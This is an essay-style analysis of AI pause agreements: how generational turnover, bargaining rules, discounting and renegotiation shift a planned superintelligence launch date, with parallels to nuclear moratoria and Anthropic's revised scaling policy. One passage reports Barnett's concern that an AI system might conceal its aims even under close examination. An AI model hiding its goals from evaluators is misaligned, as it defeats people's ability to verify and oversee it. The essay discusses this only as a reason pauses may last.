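Populations for years between the published figures are linearly interpolated. Because growth is slowing, this slightly understates the population, so the minimum number of survivors is still valid.

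A commenter in an online debate about AI pauses posted figures from ChatGPT showing that about 8 per cent of the people alive in 2025 would die within 10 years, 25 per cent within 20 and 74 per cent within 40. The first figure agrees with the UN projections, but the other two are much higher. The 40-year figure would leave only about 2.1 billion of the original cohort alive, less than half the minimum in the table. This error favours an early launch because it greatly exaggerates how many people now alive would die before a launch in the 2060s.

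Holding annual deaths at today's level instead gives an estimate that is too low, about 2.5 billion deaths over 40 years. The United Nations (2024) projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so there should be between 10 and 10.3 billion people in 2065. With 5.2 to 5.6 billion births by then, that population implies between 3.1 and 3.8 billion deaths, including those of some people born after 2025.

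The worked example has too many deaths, but it represents the arrival of newcomers well, who make up 31 per cent of its population after 20 years and 56 per cent after 40. The UN figures imply at most 30 and 56 per cent.

The death rate is a more serious weakness. Bostrom's m₀ amounts to 25 deaths a year per thousand people, and the example has about 17, but the actual figure for 2024 was 7.64, according to Statistics Times. A young population can have about 40 years of life left on average and still lose less than 1 per cent of its members a year, because most of its deaths lie decades ahead. Since a lower H means a lower threshold, both models probably make the existing-people view favour an earlier launch than it should.

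Deaths are also more concentrated among old people than in the example. By the late 2050s, more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above, up from 17 per cent in 1995, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). Newcomers in their twenties will then account for few deaths, so counting them will lower H more than it does in the example.

A rough calculation gives an upper estimate of the effect. UN projections show the worldwide death rate rising after 2026. Suppose it is 10 per thousand at the launch and, as an extreme assumption, that nobody born after the signing dies before the launch. After 28 years, people who were alive at the signing make up about 60 per cent of the population and account for all the deaths, so their death rate is about 17 per thousand.

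With an initial risk of 80 per cent that falls by 3 per cent a year, the signers then choose about year 28, but planners who count everyone alive wait until about year 41. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the dates are about years 15 and 17. The true drift would be smaller than these gaps because some newcomers do die, but if progress is slow it could well be double the five years in the worked example. For a pause of a few years, the drift would still be only months.

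### Ageing, medicine and new dangers

An older population can have a higher death rate than a younger one even when its members live longer. INED's *All countries*, a table of 2026 estimates from the French demographic institute, puts the death rate at 11.4 per thousand people in Europe and 7.5 in Africa, yet life expectancy is 79.6 years in Europe and 64.4 in Africa. Europe's death rate is higher because 21.4 per cent of its people are 65 or older, compared with 3.8 per cent in Africa.

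If the world's population ages, H rises and the existing-people view accepts more risk. This doesn't reverse the drift towards later dates if the signers used population projections, because they have already allowed for the ageing. For any given launch date, the reviewers' group still consists of the signers' group plus younger people, so its average death rate is still lower. Ageing caused by falling birth rates does make the drift smaller, because there are fewer newcomers, and if births stopped altogether there would be no drift.

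An ageing population can bring the date forward if planners assume the current death rate will stay constant. With the slower rate of safety progress, signers who assume the 2024 death rate of 7.64 per thousand choose about year 49. If the death rate has risen to 10 per thousand by the review, reviewers who make the same mistake choose about year 41. This reversal comes from the signers' poor forecasting, and they could have avoided it by consulting a population projection.

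Infants are an exception to the rule that younger people die at lower rates. INED reports that about 42 of every thousand babies born in Africa die in their first year, well above the continent's overall death rate. But only babies born in the year before the launch are still infants at the launch date, so they hardly affect the average.

Anti-ageing medicine would lower H for everyone. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. A launch in 50 years might then make sense, because most people now alive could expect to see it. Five years at present death rates, followed by 45 years at a tenth of those rates, carry about the same risk of death as nine and a half years at present rates. Bostrom considers such medicine more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, which is also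 when turnover matters most.

The drift would shrink if the medicine gave old people the same death rate as young people, since newcomers would again be identical to everyone else. If it also cut the death rate before launch to 1/1,400, H would equal m₁ and the threshold in the basic formula would be zero. Waiting would then be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk at all. Bostrom finds that planners would still launch eventually if life afterwards were much better and they discounted the future. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the lower death rate lengthens his preferred pauses only moderately, partly because he assumes most of the safety gains come early. At 1.5 per cent it lengthens them more, especially where the launch risk remains high.

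Whether such a treatment makes the view inconsistent depends on when people learn about it. If the signers expect it, their plan already includes the longer wait. If researchers discover it unexpectedly in year 15, the date changes in response to new evidence.

New dangers have the opposite effect. Bostrom warns that AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or trigger a major war, so he also models a death rate that doubles to 1/20, which shortens the preferred pause slightly. In the worked example, adding 1/40 to everyone's yearly death rate has a larger effect, bringing the signers' date forward to year 10.7 and the eventual launch to year 11.3. Old and young face the new danger equally, so age makes less difference to their overall death rates and the drift falls from nearly five years to about seven months.

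### Counting newcomers from the start

The signers could remove the drift by counting, from the outset, everyone who will be alive at the launch, since they can forecast how many people there will be and their ages. But who is alive at the launch depends on its date, so the signers have to find a date that is best for the people who will be alive when it arrives.

In the worked example, only year 28.2 meets this condition. In year 23.5 the launch risk is 39 per cent, but the whole population accepts only 34 per cent, so people alive then would gain by waiting. By year 35 the risk has fallen to 28 per cent, so people alive in the preceding years would have gained from an earlier launch. Signers who count the newcomers therefore choose year 28.2 from the start. Reviewers who apply the same rule in year 10 or year 20 also choose it, because they use the same forecast of who will be alive.

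Economists reached a comparable solution for public spending. Calvo and Obstfeld (1988), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes*, consider a planner who serves overlapping generations with limited lifespans. Under one kind of utilitarian objective, the planner can first choose how much society should consume at each date and then divide that amount among the people alive. Other objectives produce plans that the planner later wants to abandon, for reasons the economist Robert Strotz explained in 1956. In an earlier version, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, Calvo and Obstfeld (1985) show that some of these objectives are quite plausible and suggest restrictions on the planner's preferences that avoid the problem. The repair to the pause similarly changes the objective, so that a person's weight doesn't jump from zero to full on the day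 she is born.

Calvo and Obstfeld also point out that a government with a sound objective may still have to change its plan if its taxes are too crude, for example if it must charge everyone alive on a given date the same amount. A launch date is similarly crude, since an 80-year-old can't have a launch in year 13 while a newborn has one in year 36. In the worked example, however, this doesn't make the preferred date drift. Planners who count the newcomers from the start keep to their original date, even though they must impose it on everyone.

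The closest economic parallel to the drift is a model by Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015), in which each generation lives for two periods and each government serves only the generations alive in its own period. Today's government gives no weight to people born in the next period, but the next government does. From today's point of view, the next government will save too much and give too little to the old. The old lose influence in a long pause for the same reason, since reviewers also count young people who are harmed less by waiting. In a later version, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) note that earlier economists had recognised that disagreements between living generations could make plausible social objectives inconsistent, but had not explored the form of this inconsistency.

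If the signers count the newcomers, they give up the date that is best for the original cohort, and their chance of seeing a success falls slightly, from 39.4 to 38.7 per cent. Someone who holds the existing-people view strictly has no reason to accept this in year 0, because on that view the people who benefit don't yet count. The repaired view is still far from longtermism, since it gives no weight to anyone born after the launch. A longtermist would consider year 28.2, with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, much too early, and would still have to bargain for a longer pause.

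## What happens when the bargain is struck again partway through

A compromise between the existing-people view and the longtermist view can shift even if neither side changes its mind. By the time of a review, the parties have already spent years waiting, which no new deal can undo, and each side has different stakes in the remaining years. How far the launch date moves, and in which direction, depends on how the parties bargain and what happens while they disagree.

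### Splitting the difference again

In a hypothetical case, existing people want a launch in year 23.5, based on the age-dependent death rates in the worked example above. Longtermists want year 60, because they expect safety work to stall then, with the launch risk at about 13 per cent. The two sides sign a treaty to launch at the midpoint, year 41.75. About 43 per cent of the original cohort would still be alive then, and the launch risk would be 22 per cent.

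Suppose the parties later set the treaty aside and split the difference again, using the dates that each side prefers at the time.

| When the parties bargain | Existing people's date | Longtermists' date | Midpoint | Original cohort alive at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 23.5 | Year 60 | Year 41.75 | 43% |
| Year 20 | Year 26.9 | Year 60 | Year 43.5 | 41% |
| Year 30 | At once | Year 60 | Year 45 | 39% |
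| Year 40 | At once | Year 60 | Year 50 | 34% |
| Year 50 | At once | Year 60 | Year 55 | 29% |

Until year 28, the midpoint moves because of turnover. Births push existing people's preferred date back by 3.4 years between the signing and year 20, and the midpoint moves half as far. After year 28, existing people want an immediate launch, so each further year of waiting moves their preferred date a year later and the midpoint half a year later. This would happen even if nobody had been born since the signing, because the original cohort would also want an immediate launch by then. Most of the drift therefore comes from the bargaining, not from turnover.

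The two sides also make their concessions at different times. Existing people concede gradually, by waiting each year after their preferred date has passed, while longtermists concede all at once, by accepting a launch in year 42 instead of year 60. If the talks reopen in year 40, existing people have already made most of their concession and longtermists have made none of theirs, but the two sides negotiate the new split as if neither had conceded anything.

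More generally, let L be the longtermists' date, t the year of the talks, and w the longtermists' share of the bargaining weight, which is one half in the example. Once existing people want an immediate launch, the parties agree on a date T such that

T − t = w(L − t)

The remaining wait equals the weight times the remaining gap. It shrinks as the years pass but reaches zero only when t = L, so parties who renegotiate continually don't launch until year 60. That is the longtermists' preferred date, even though they appear to compromise in every round. The original cohort's average chance of living to see a successful launch falls from 33 per cent under the signed treaty to 22 per cent with a launch in year 60.

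Even a small weight has this effect if reviews are frequent enough. If longtermists have only a tenth of the bargaining weight, the first agreement is for year 27, but yearly reviews postpone the launch into the early 50s. Rarer reviews cause less delay because the agreed date can arrive before the next round of talks. With equal weights, the launch comes in year 55 if reviews happen every ten years and in year 50 if they happen every 20 years. A single review in year 20 delays the launch by less than two years.

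These results depend above all on the pause continuing during the talks. Existing people accept a new split in year 40 only because they can't launch without the other side's consent. If they could insist on the signed date, the treaty would hold.

If the pause instead lapsed whenever the parties failed to agree, renegotiation would tend to bring the launch forward. In year 20, existing people would still vote to extend the pause, because they want to wait until year 26.9. After year 28, they would do better to let the talks fail. Unless longtermists could offer them something other than a launch date, the launch would come in year 28, more than 13 years before the treaty allows it.

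The example also measures each side's concession in calendar years, which ignores that a year's delay may matter far more to one side than to the other. Richer theories of bargaining start from what each side stands to gain or lose.

### Recomputing a bargain along the agreed path

The same difficulty arises in cooperative differential games. In a differential game, players continuously make choices that change something they share, such as a stock of fish, and each player's payoff builds up over time. In the cooperative version, the players agree on a joint plan at the start. They can choose the plan using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

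Petrosyan and Yeung, in *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, credit Haurie with discovering the problem in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976). Haurie pointed out that the Nash solution, applied directly to such a game, is not dynamically consistent. If the players follow the agreed path for a while and then compute the solution again, they may get a different plan. The new calculation leaves out payoffs already received, and the shared stock has changed, which changes what each player could get alone.

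At the start, each player expects at least as much from the whole plan as from acting alone. But a player who receives most of her benefits early may later find that the rest of the plan is worth less to her than leaving. Petrosyan and Yeung solve this by spreading each player's payoff over time so that nobody ever gains by leaving. A pause could do the same only by delivering some of the benefits of AI in stages.

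*On a class of linear-state differential games* (Hoof, 2020) distinguishes two requirements for a bargain. A bargain is subgame individually rational if every party continues to do at least as well under it as without it, and time-consistent if renegotiating it later yields the original solution. The year-42 treaty is not time-consistent, because by year 30 the midpoint has moved to year 45. Whether it remains individually rational depends on what would happen without it. In year 30, existing people prefer the treaty to an endless pause, but they would rather launch immediately.

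The alternative to an agreement also affects how much each side can demand. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency in Linear-State and Homogeneous Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games*, considers players who can renegotiate at any moment. In one version, players who fail to agree never cooperate again. Each player's weight in the joint plan then equals her bargaining power divided by her gain from the agreement. A player with little to gain therefore gets a large weight, and the weights change as the gains do. No player ever does better by leaving the resulting plan, but the threat to end cooperation permanently is credible only if talks can't reopen.

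In the other version, talks can resume immediately, so a disagreement interrupts cooperation only briefly. This makes the announced plan credible, but Marín-Solano finds no general guarantee that every player continues to do better under it than without cooperation.

Whether talks can reopen matters when a pause continues until both sides agree to end it. If failing to agree meant that nobody could ever launch, longtermists would also lose a great deal, and they might settle for year 42. But if talks can reopen, longtermists know that existing people will still consent to a launch in year 60, so they lose nothing by rejecting every earlier date.

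If the pause lapses during disagreement, existing people have an even stronger bargaining position. In most differential games, a short spell without cooperation does limited harm that the players can repair afterwards. But here, an AI launch can happen during such a spell, and nobody can undo it.

### Adding up patient and impatient preferences

Instead of bargaining, a single government that gives some credence to both views might score each possible launch date under each view, add the scores, and choose the date with the highest total. This procedure can also produce a different date at each review, and in the next example the date moves earlier.

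*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) explains the mechanism with a two-person household. Constantine values a benefit tomorrow half as much as the same benefit today, and Patience values it 80 per cent as much. They can have 10 units of well-being each today or 15 each tomorrow. The total value is 20 if they take the benefit today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 if they wait, so they don't wait.

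If both options are a day further away, the earlier one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so the household plans to wait. The next day, the options are again worth 20 and 19.5, so the household abandons its plan and takes the earlier one. Neither person's preferences have changed. Constantine discounts future benefits more steeply than Patience does, so she has more influence over plans for the distant future, but he regains influence as the date approaches.

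Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem also arises when a group combines its members' preferences in ways other than adding up scores. If members discount the future at different constant rates and all share the consequences of each decision, any collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences must either follow a single member's preferences or be time-inconsistent. This holds however small the difference in rates. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group favoured early benefits more strongly when those benefits were immediate, and fewer than 2 per cent chose consistently.

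The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also shows that non-dictatorial voting methods produce intransitive decisions, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Intransitivity is less of a threat to a pause because the theorem concerns a wide range of possible streams of benefits, whereas the parties here choose a single date. If each voter likes a date less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting selects the median voter's favourite without a cycle.

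The two moral views differ in much the same way as Constantine and Patience. Existing people may die before a launch, so the existing-people view discounts distant launches at the death rate, while the longtermist view hardly discounts them at all. To see the effect, suppose the death rate is Bostrom's constant 1/40 a year. The launch risk p(T) starts at 80 per cent and falls by 3 per cent a year until year 60, when it stops falling. In year t, the government scores a launch in year T as

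(1 − p(T)) · e^(−(T−t)/40) + (1 − p(T))

The first term represents the existing-people view and is the average living person's chance of surviving to a successful launch. The second represents the longtermist view and is the chance that the launch succeeds. The formula leaves out the years people live before the launch, which matter little compared with the 1,400 years that may follow it.

On its own, the existing-people view favours launching in year 19, both at the signing and at every review before then. The longtermist view always favours year 60. The joint date moves earlier even though neither side's preferred date changes. At the signing, the government chooses year 59. In year 20 it chooses year 40, and it actually launches in year 33.

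The launch date moves because the existing-people side has more at stake in late launches than it did at the signing. At the signing, the average person has only a 37 per cent chance of living to year 40, so a launch in year 40 adds little to the existing-people score. By year 20, the average living person has a 61 per cent chance of reaching year 40, while the longtermist score for that launch is unchanged. As the existing-people side gains influence, the government accepts more risk, and it launches in year 33 at a risk of 29 per cent instead of the planned 13 per cent.

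This drift is the opposite of the one under the repeated midpoint rule because the two procedures give the parties different powers. Under the midpoint rule, existing people need the longtermists' consent to launch, and their bargaining position weakens over the years. In the government's calculation, nobody has a veto, so a launch can be approved at any review as the living come to have more at stake. A prediction about renegotiation therefore needs to specify the procedure as well as the moral views.

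### Keeping the original weights

Millner and Heal argue that the impossibility result depends on how Jackson and Yariv define time consistency. Their definition combines stationarity with time invariance, so it requires a group to reassess its options in the same way at every date. Without that requirement, a group can respect all its members' preferences and still keep to its plan.

They raise a related objection to the laboratory evidence, which Jackson and Yariv published in 2014. The participants made one-off choices between streams of benefits. To test whether people keep to a plan, an experimenter would have to let them choose, deliver the first benefit, and then ask them to choose again from what remains.

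The solution is to judge every later decision from a fixed first date. If a person values a benefit next year at β times its value this year, and her weight in year 0 is w₀, then her weight in year t must be proportional to w₀βᵗ. An impatient person has a lower β, so her relative weight falls over time. In the household example, Constantine's weight relative to Patience's would be multiplied by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, each day. The household would then wait on the second day, as it had planned.

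In a 2023 correction to Millner and Heal, Wei Ma showed that this formula always produces consistency but is not always the only way to achieve it. It is the only way if all the members have different discount rates, as the two sides do in the government's calculation.

Millner and Heal show that the falling weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's welfare over the whole period since the first date, so they don't have to mean that anyone's welfare matters less. On this interpretation, Constantine has no complaint when his weight in later decisions falls, because he has already had the early benefits he cared about most. If the group instead keeps the weights constant but counts only future welfare, the inconsistency returns.

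Applied to the pause, the formula reduces the weight of the existing-people side by about 2.5 per cent a year. By year 20 that side has 61 per cent of its original weight, and the government again chooses year 59. The annual reduction equals the proportion of people who die each year, so keeping the original weights amounts to counting only the original cohort and letting its influence shrink as its members die. If reviewers instead count everyone alive, and births have replaced the deaths, the existing-people side regains its full weight. The joint date moves because of turnover in this example, unlike in the repeated midpoint.

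The parties therefore have to choose between keeping the original weights and treating everyone alive at the time equally. Keeping the weights preserves the agreement, but the existing-people side of the calculation would then give no weight to people born since the signing, who would make up 77 per cent of the population by year 59. Equal treatment includes them, but it produces a launch in year 33, which the longtermists would have rejected at the signing.

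The case for fixed weights is strongest when the same people are present throughout, as with the twins Ada and Bertha. Millner and Heal suggest that the date the twins inherited has special moral significance, and Ada has already enjoyed what she has spent since. A child born in year 10 of a pause has received nothing comparable, so the argument gives little reason to leave her out.

Millner and Heal also describe a consistent way to include people not yet born, which is to add up the lifetime welfare of everyone born at any date, using weights set in advance. This approach, which the existing-people view rules out, would require the living to set aside their own opinions about how much future generations matter.

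### When reopening the agreement helps both sides

Many renegotiations don't raise this conflict, because both sides would rather change the treaty than keep it. Suppose the year-42 treaty remains in force unless both sides agree to replace it. In year 20, researchers unexpectedly find a method that lowers the launch risk as far as they think possible. Longtermists no longer gain anything by waiting, and existing people are dying in the meantime, so both sides want to launch early.

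Bad news can have the same effect. If tests in year 40 show that the risk is still 70 per cent and falling by only 3 per cent a year, even existing people will want to wait about 20 more years. Holding the parties to year 42 would then harm both sides by their own standards.

Renegotiation is easiest to justify when something has happened that the signers didn't foresee and both sides prefer the new date to the old one. Choosing the midpoint again meets neither condition. Without news, any move between the two sides' preferred dates makes one side worse off, because longtermists lose from an earlier launch and existing people lose from a later one. If the treaty stays in force by default, one side will veto any such change. The parties could still trade over other matters, such as by accepting a slightly earlier launch in return for more spending on safety research.

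Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if it survives this kind of reopening. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin developed the idea for two players who meet repeatedly. Such players can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. But if the punishment is for both to stop cooperating for ever, it hurts the victim as well as the cheat. After a breach, both would prefer to forgive and start again, and a player who expects forgiveness has less reason to keep the agreement.

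Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no sequence of events leads to a future that both players like less than another future within the same equilibrium. It is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, no sequence of events leads to a future that both like less than one offered by some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In practice, the victim of a breach must do at least as well during the punishment as under normal cooperation, so that she has no wish to call the punishment off.

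A pause treaty might include the threat that any breach will end all limits on AI development. If both sides fear an unregulated race, they will want to restore the limits after a breach, which makes the threat much less credible. A ten-year extension of the pause would be a more credible penalty for a government that tries to launch early. Longtermists would welcome the extension because it moves the launch closer to year 60, so they would refuse to waive it. Farrell and Maskin's theory applies only loosely here because it assumes that the same players can always play again, whereas the parties to a pause change and a launch happens once.

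Turnover can also lead both sides to agree to renegotiate a treaty. If longtermists have a tenth of the bargaining weight, the treaty sets the launch for year 27. By the time that date approaches, births have moved existing people's preferred date to year 28, so both sides would rather wait. This delay is only about a year. Under the upper estimate of drift given earlier, however, existing people's preferred date moves from year 28 to about year 41. The treaty would then set the launch for year 31, and both sides would later agree to wait about ten years longer. The signers could have foreseen this postponement, and those who counted only the original cohort would have opposed it.

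## Pressure to end a pause early and pressure to extend it

People alive late in a long pause may want to end it before the agreed launch date because further waiting no longer helps them, while the people in charge may keep extending it because they lose little by waiting. Births weaken the pressure to end a pause early, and replacing officials with others of the same age strengthens the pressure to extend it.

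### When the living would gain by breaking the agreement

Under the year-42 treaty from the worked example, launching immediately is best on the existing-people view from year 28 onward, about 14 years before the treaty ends.

In year 30, an immediate launch would give the average living person about 951 expected years of life, while keeping the treaty would give about 894. The population as a whole would therefore gain by breaking the treaty, but people under about 33 would do better to wait, because they are likely to survive until year 42 and would then face a safer launch.

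Generational turnover reduces the pressure to end a pause early. In year 30, surviving members of the original cohort would gain about 120 years each from an immediate launch, while people born since the signing would lose about 25 years on average. Without any births, the case for breaking the treaty would be about twice as strong.

Supporters of the existing-people view have not reversed their preference here either. In year 0 they already preferred year 23.5 to year 42, and they accepted the later date only to get an agreement. If they break the treaty in year 30, they are abandoning that bargain without having changed their minds about which date is best.

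The gain from launching at once instead of keeping the treaty peaks in about year 27, at nearly 60 years per person. By year 40 it has shrunk to about 13 years, because little waiting remains. The pressure to end the treaty early is therefore greatest well before it expires.

### The one-per-cent rule

In an online debate about AI pauses, one participant criticised a rule that might appeal to people who consider only the interests of those now alive. Under this rule, society should slow AI development only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. The participant argued that following the rule consistently would probably end humanity within a century, because it means accepting at least a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster AI.

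The arithmetic is correct if the risk recurs. Humanity's chance of surviving 100 independent yearly risks of 1 per cent is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and extinction becomes more likely than not after 69 years. Each generation could accept its share without seeming reckless, because the yearly danger would be close to the present death rate of about 0.8 per cent. If each generation counts only its own members, none considers the loss of everyone who would have come later.

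But a single launch doesn't create a new risk every year. In the worked example, people who follow the rule wait until another year of safety work would remove less than one percentage point of risk. They reach that point in about year 29, when a launch has a 33 per cent chance of killing everyone. That risk is enormous, but they take it only once, so it doesn't grow as generations pass.

Another participant replied that someone who wanted as many living people as possible to survive for over 1,000 years would avoid gambles that were likely to kill everyone sooner or later. The participant expected few comparable trade-offs after AI, and thought that even the one-per-cent rule would probably justify waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability.

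The rule would also become stricter after a successful launch. If the death rate fell to 1/1,400 a year, about 0.07 per cent of the population would die during another year's delay, so people would accept only much smaller risks to avoid it. Even if they accepted a 0.07 per cent risk every year, the total risk over a century would be about 7 per cent. The original argument is stronger if AI arrives as a long series of dangerous systems, none of which does much to reduce deaths from other causes. People would then have a new reason to gamble with each system, and the death rate would stay high enough to make gambling attractive.

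### Two broken schedules

In March 1980 Sweden held an advisory referendum on nuclear power in which all three options involved eventually giving it up. Parliament then decided to close the country's reactors by 2010. In 1997 three parties agreed to drop the deadline. In June 2010, with ten of the country's twelve reactors still running, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

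Nobody under 48 in 2010 had been old enough to vote in the 1980 referendum, so turnover may have contributed to the reversal. But probably more than half of the people who could vote then were still alive. Supporters of new reactors pointed to climate change, which had received little attention in 1980. The Centre Party, which had led the opposition to nuclear power, had accepted a compromise with its coalition partners in 2009. New evidence and party bargaining could explain the reversal even if the electorate had stayed the same.

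Anthropic abandoned a commitment much faster. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Only 29 months passed between Anthropic's 2023 promise about pausing and the change to it. About 2 per cent of the world's population died in that time, and Dario Amodei ran the company throughout, so neither a new generation nor a new leader can explain the change. Competition can, because a company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its position without making the world much safer. The change could count as a response to evidence if the race had become closer than Anthropic expected in 2023. If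 the company had foreseen the competition, it could have predicted that it would not want to keep the promise.

### How a pause can go on indefinitely

In a footnote, Bostrom describes two ways people could keep postponing a launch without ever deciding to abandon it. The first is hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount events steeply over the near future but only slightly over the distant future. His example is someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this behaviour only if it were about 50 per cent a minute, which would be absurd in most other decisions.

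Suppose people value an event D years away at 1/(1 + D) of its full value. A launch brings 10 units of danger on the day and 16 units of benefit a year later. On the launch date, the danger counts as 10 and the benefit as 16/2 = 8, so they postpone. A launch next year seems worthwhile, because the danger counts as 10/2 = 5 and the benefit, two years away, as 16/3, or about 5.3. They sincerely plan to launch then, but when the date arrives they face the same choice and postpone again.

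Hyperbolic discounting can also shorten a pause if the benefits would come sooner than the dangers, as they might for a dying patient who expects a cure within weeks. Neither effect depends on generational turnover.

The second mechanism can operate even if every individual is consistent. If the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, waiting decades may be in their interest. But by the planned date, others of similar age and health may have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait.

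Suppose whoever is in charge is always 45 and has a 0.3 per cent annual chance of dying, roughly the rate at that age in a rich country. That chance doubles every eight years as she ages, and she chooses the launch date that maximises her own expected years of life. The launch risk again starts at 80 per cent and falls by 3 per cent a year.

| When the 45-year-old decides | Her preferred launch date | Her age at that date | Launch risk at that date |
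|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 23 | 68 | 40% |
| Year 20 | Year 36 | 61 | 27% |
| Year 40 | Year 50 | 55 | 17% |
| Year 60 | Year 65 | 50 | 11% |
| Year 81 | At once | 45 | 7% |

Each decision-maker has a consistent plan and would launch on her chosen date if she were still in charge. But if a new 45-year-old always takes over before then, nobody launches until the risk meets the threshold for someone with a 0.3 per cent death rate:

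p = (0.003 − 0.0007)/(0.003 + 0.0305) ≈ 7%

This happens in about year 81, compared with year 28 for the whole population. Only about 11 per cent of the original cohort would still be alive, and the cohort's average chance of living to see a successful launch would be 10 per cent, down from 39 per cent with a launch in year 28. In the worked example, births and deaths in the whole population delay the launch by less than five years, but replacing the people in charge delays it by more than 50.

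The result depends on the officials' ages and terms of office. If the decision-maker is always 65, the launch comes in about year 28, the same as for the whole population. If a new 45-year-old takes over every four years and can launch at any time during her term, the launch comes in about year 68. The calculation assumes that officials consider only their own survival. If they gave equal weight to everyone alive, their own ages wouldn't matter.

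### Barnett's forecast of an indefinite pause

Some writers expected long pauses for reasons that had little to do with turnover. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed, predictable end. He defined advanced AI as systems that could cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual work.

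Barnett noted that governments and scientists had lifted some moratoriums quickly, including the 1974 halt to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Others had turned into lasting bans, such as those on human cloning. He thought an AI pause could become indefinite if governments banned AI outright, extended a temporary pause, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. As an example of an extended pause, he cited Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident, which was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant.

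He thought that governments would extend an AI pause by default because nobody knew how to prove a new system safe. An AI system might conceal its aims even under close examination, and he doubted that companies could rule this out within decades. Computing power would also accumulate during a pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A longer pause might lead to a larger jump, and governments might become more reluctant to end it.

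None of these causes depends on generational turnover. Turnover plays a role only in Barnett's more remote scenario of a permanent pause, in which people under a stable world government gradually come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. He didn't consider this scenario particularly plausible. It would also require people's values to change, which the drift of the existing-people view does not.

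Barnett argued that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. One commenter replied that states would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting one, and that most of the benefits of promoting a pause didn't require it to be indefinite. If that is right, Barnett's main objection to a long pause is weaker, but such a pause is also less likely. Another commenter wanted lasting restrictions on dangerous systems, with exceptions for those that experts found safe. Barnett answered that a moratorium ordinarily means not building the technology at all until it ends.

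The restrictions Barnett had in mind had not appeared in the United States by late 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei was still calling for legislation, including rules to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved correspondingly. Such rules could produce Barnett's third kind of indefinite pause if lawmakers demanded more than any company could demonstrate. Barnett also expected calls for regulation to grow as AI improved, and by 2026 the heads of leading laboratories were making them. But he gave no date by which a long pause would begin, so the absence of one after three years is weak evidence about whether his estimate was reasonable.

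### A nine-month moratorium that has lasted 34 years

In 1992 the United States Congress imposed a nine-month halt on nuclear tests. President Bill Clinton extended it in 1993 and again in later years, and in 1996 he signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the country has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since September 1992.

The moratorium's future is uncertain. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered testing to resume, but the US government has not made clear whether this will include nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. An underground blast in Nevada, reported in October 2026, used only conventional explosives. It was meant to improve the detection of secret tests of a kind that China has allegedly conducted, according to Trevithick (2026),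 *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

The global moratorium on nuclear testing was also still in force in 2026, according to Robert Floyd, who heads the international body preparing to enforce the test-ban treaty. In an interview described in Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, he warned that a test by one major nuclear power could start a "domino effect". None of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers has tested since the mid-1990s. North Korea last tested in 2017.

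Generational turnover is not needed to explain why the US moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted, although about two-fifths of Americans were born after it began. Experts cited in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) say that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and gain a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States already has data from more than a thousand tests and can study its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so it gives up relatively little by continuing the moratorium. A country that pauses AI development may give up much more, including new medicines and economic growth, so an AI pause would probably be harder to sustain than the testing moratorium has been.

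### Competition and forgone benefits

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over the date. The 45-year-olds in the calculation above can wait until year 81 only if nobody else can launch first.

The strength of this competition depends on who imposes the pause. If the leading developer pauses alone, Bostrom expects the pause to end when a competitor catches up, and he estimates that current leads are a few months at most. A government can impose a longer pause on all the companies under its control, but foreign developers can continue. A tightly enforced global ban stops both domestic and foreign competitors, which makes it the most effective way to secure a long pause and also the most likely to become permanent.

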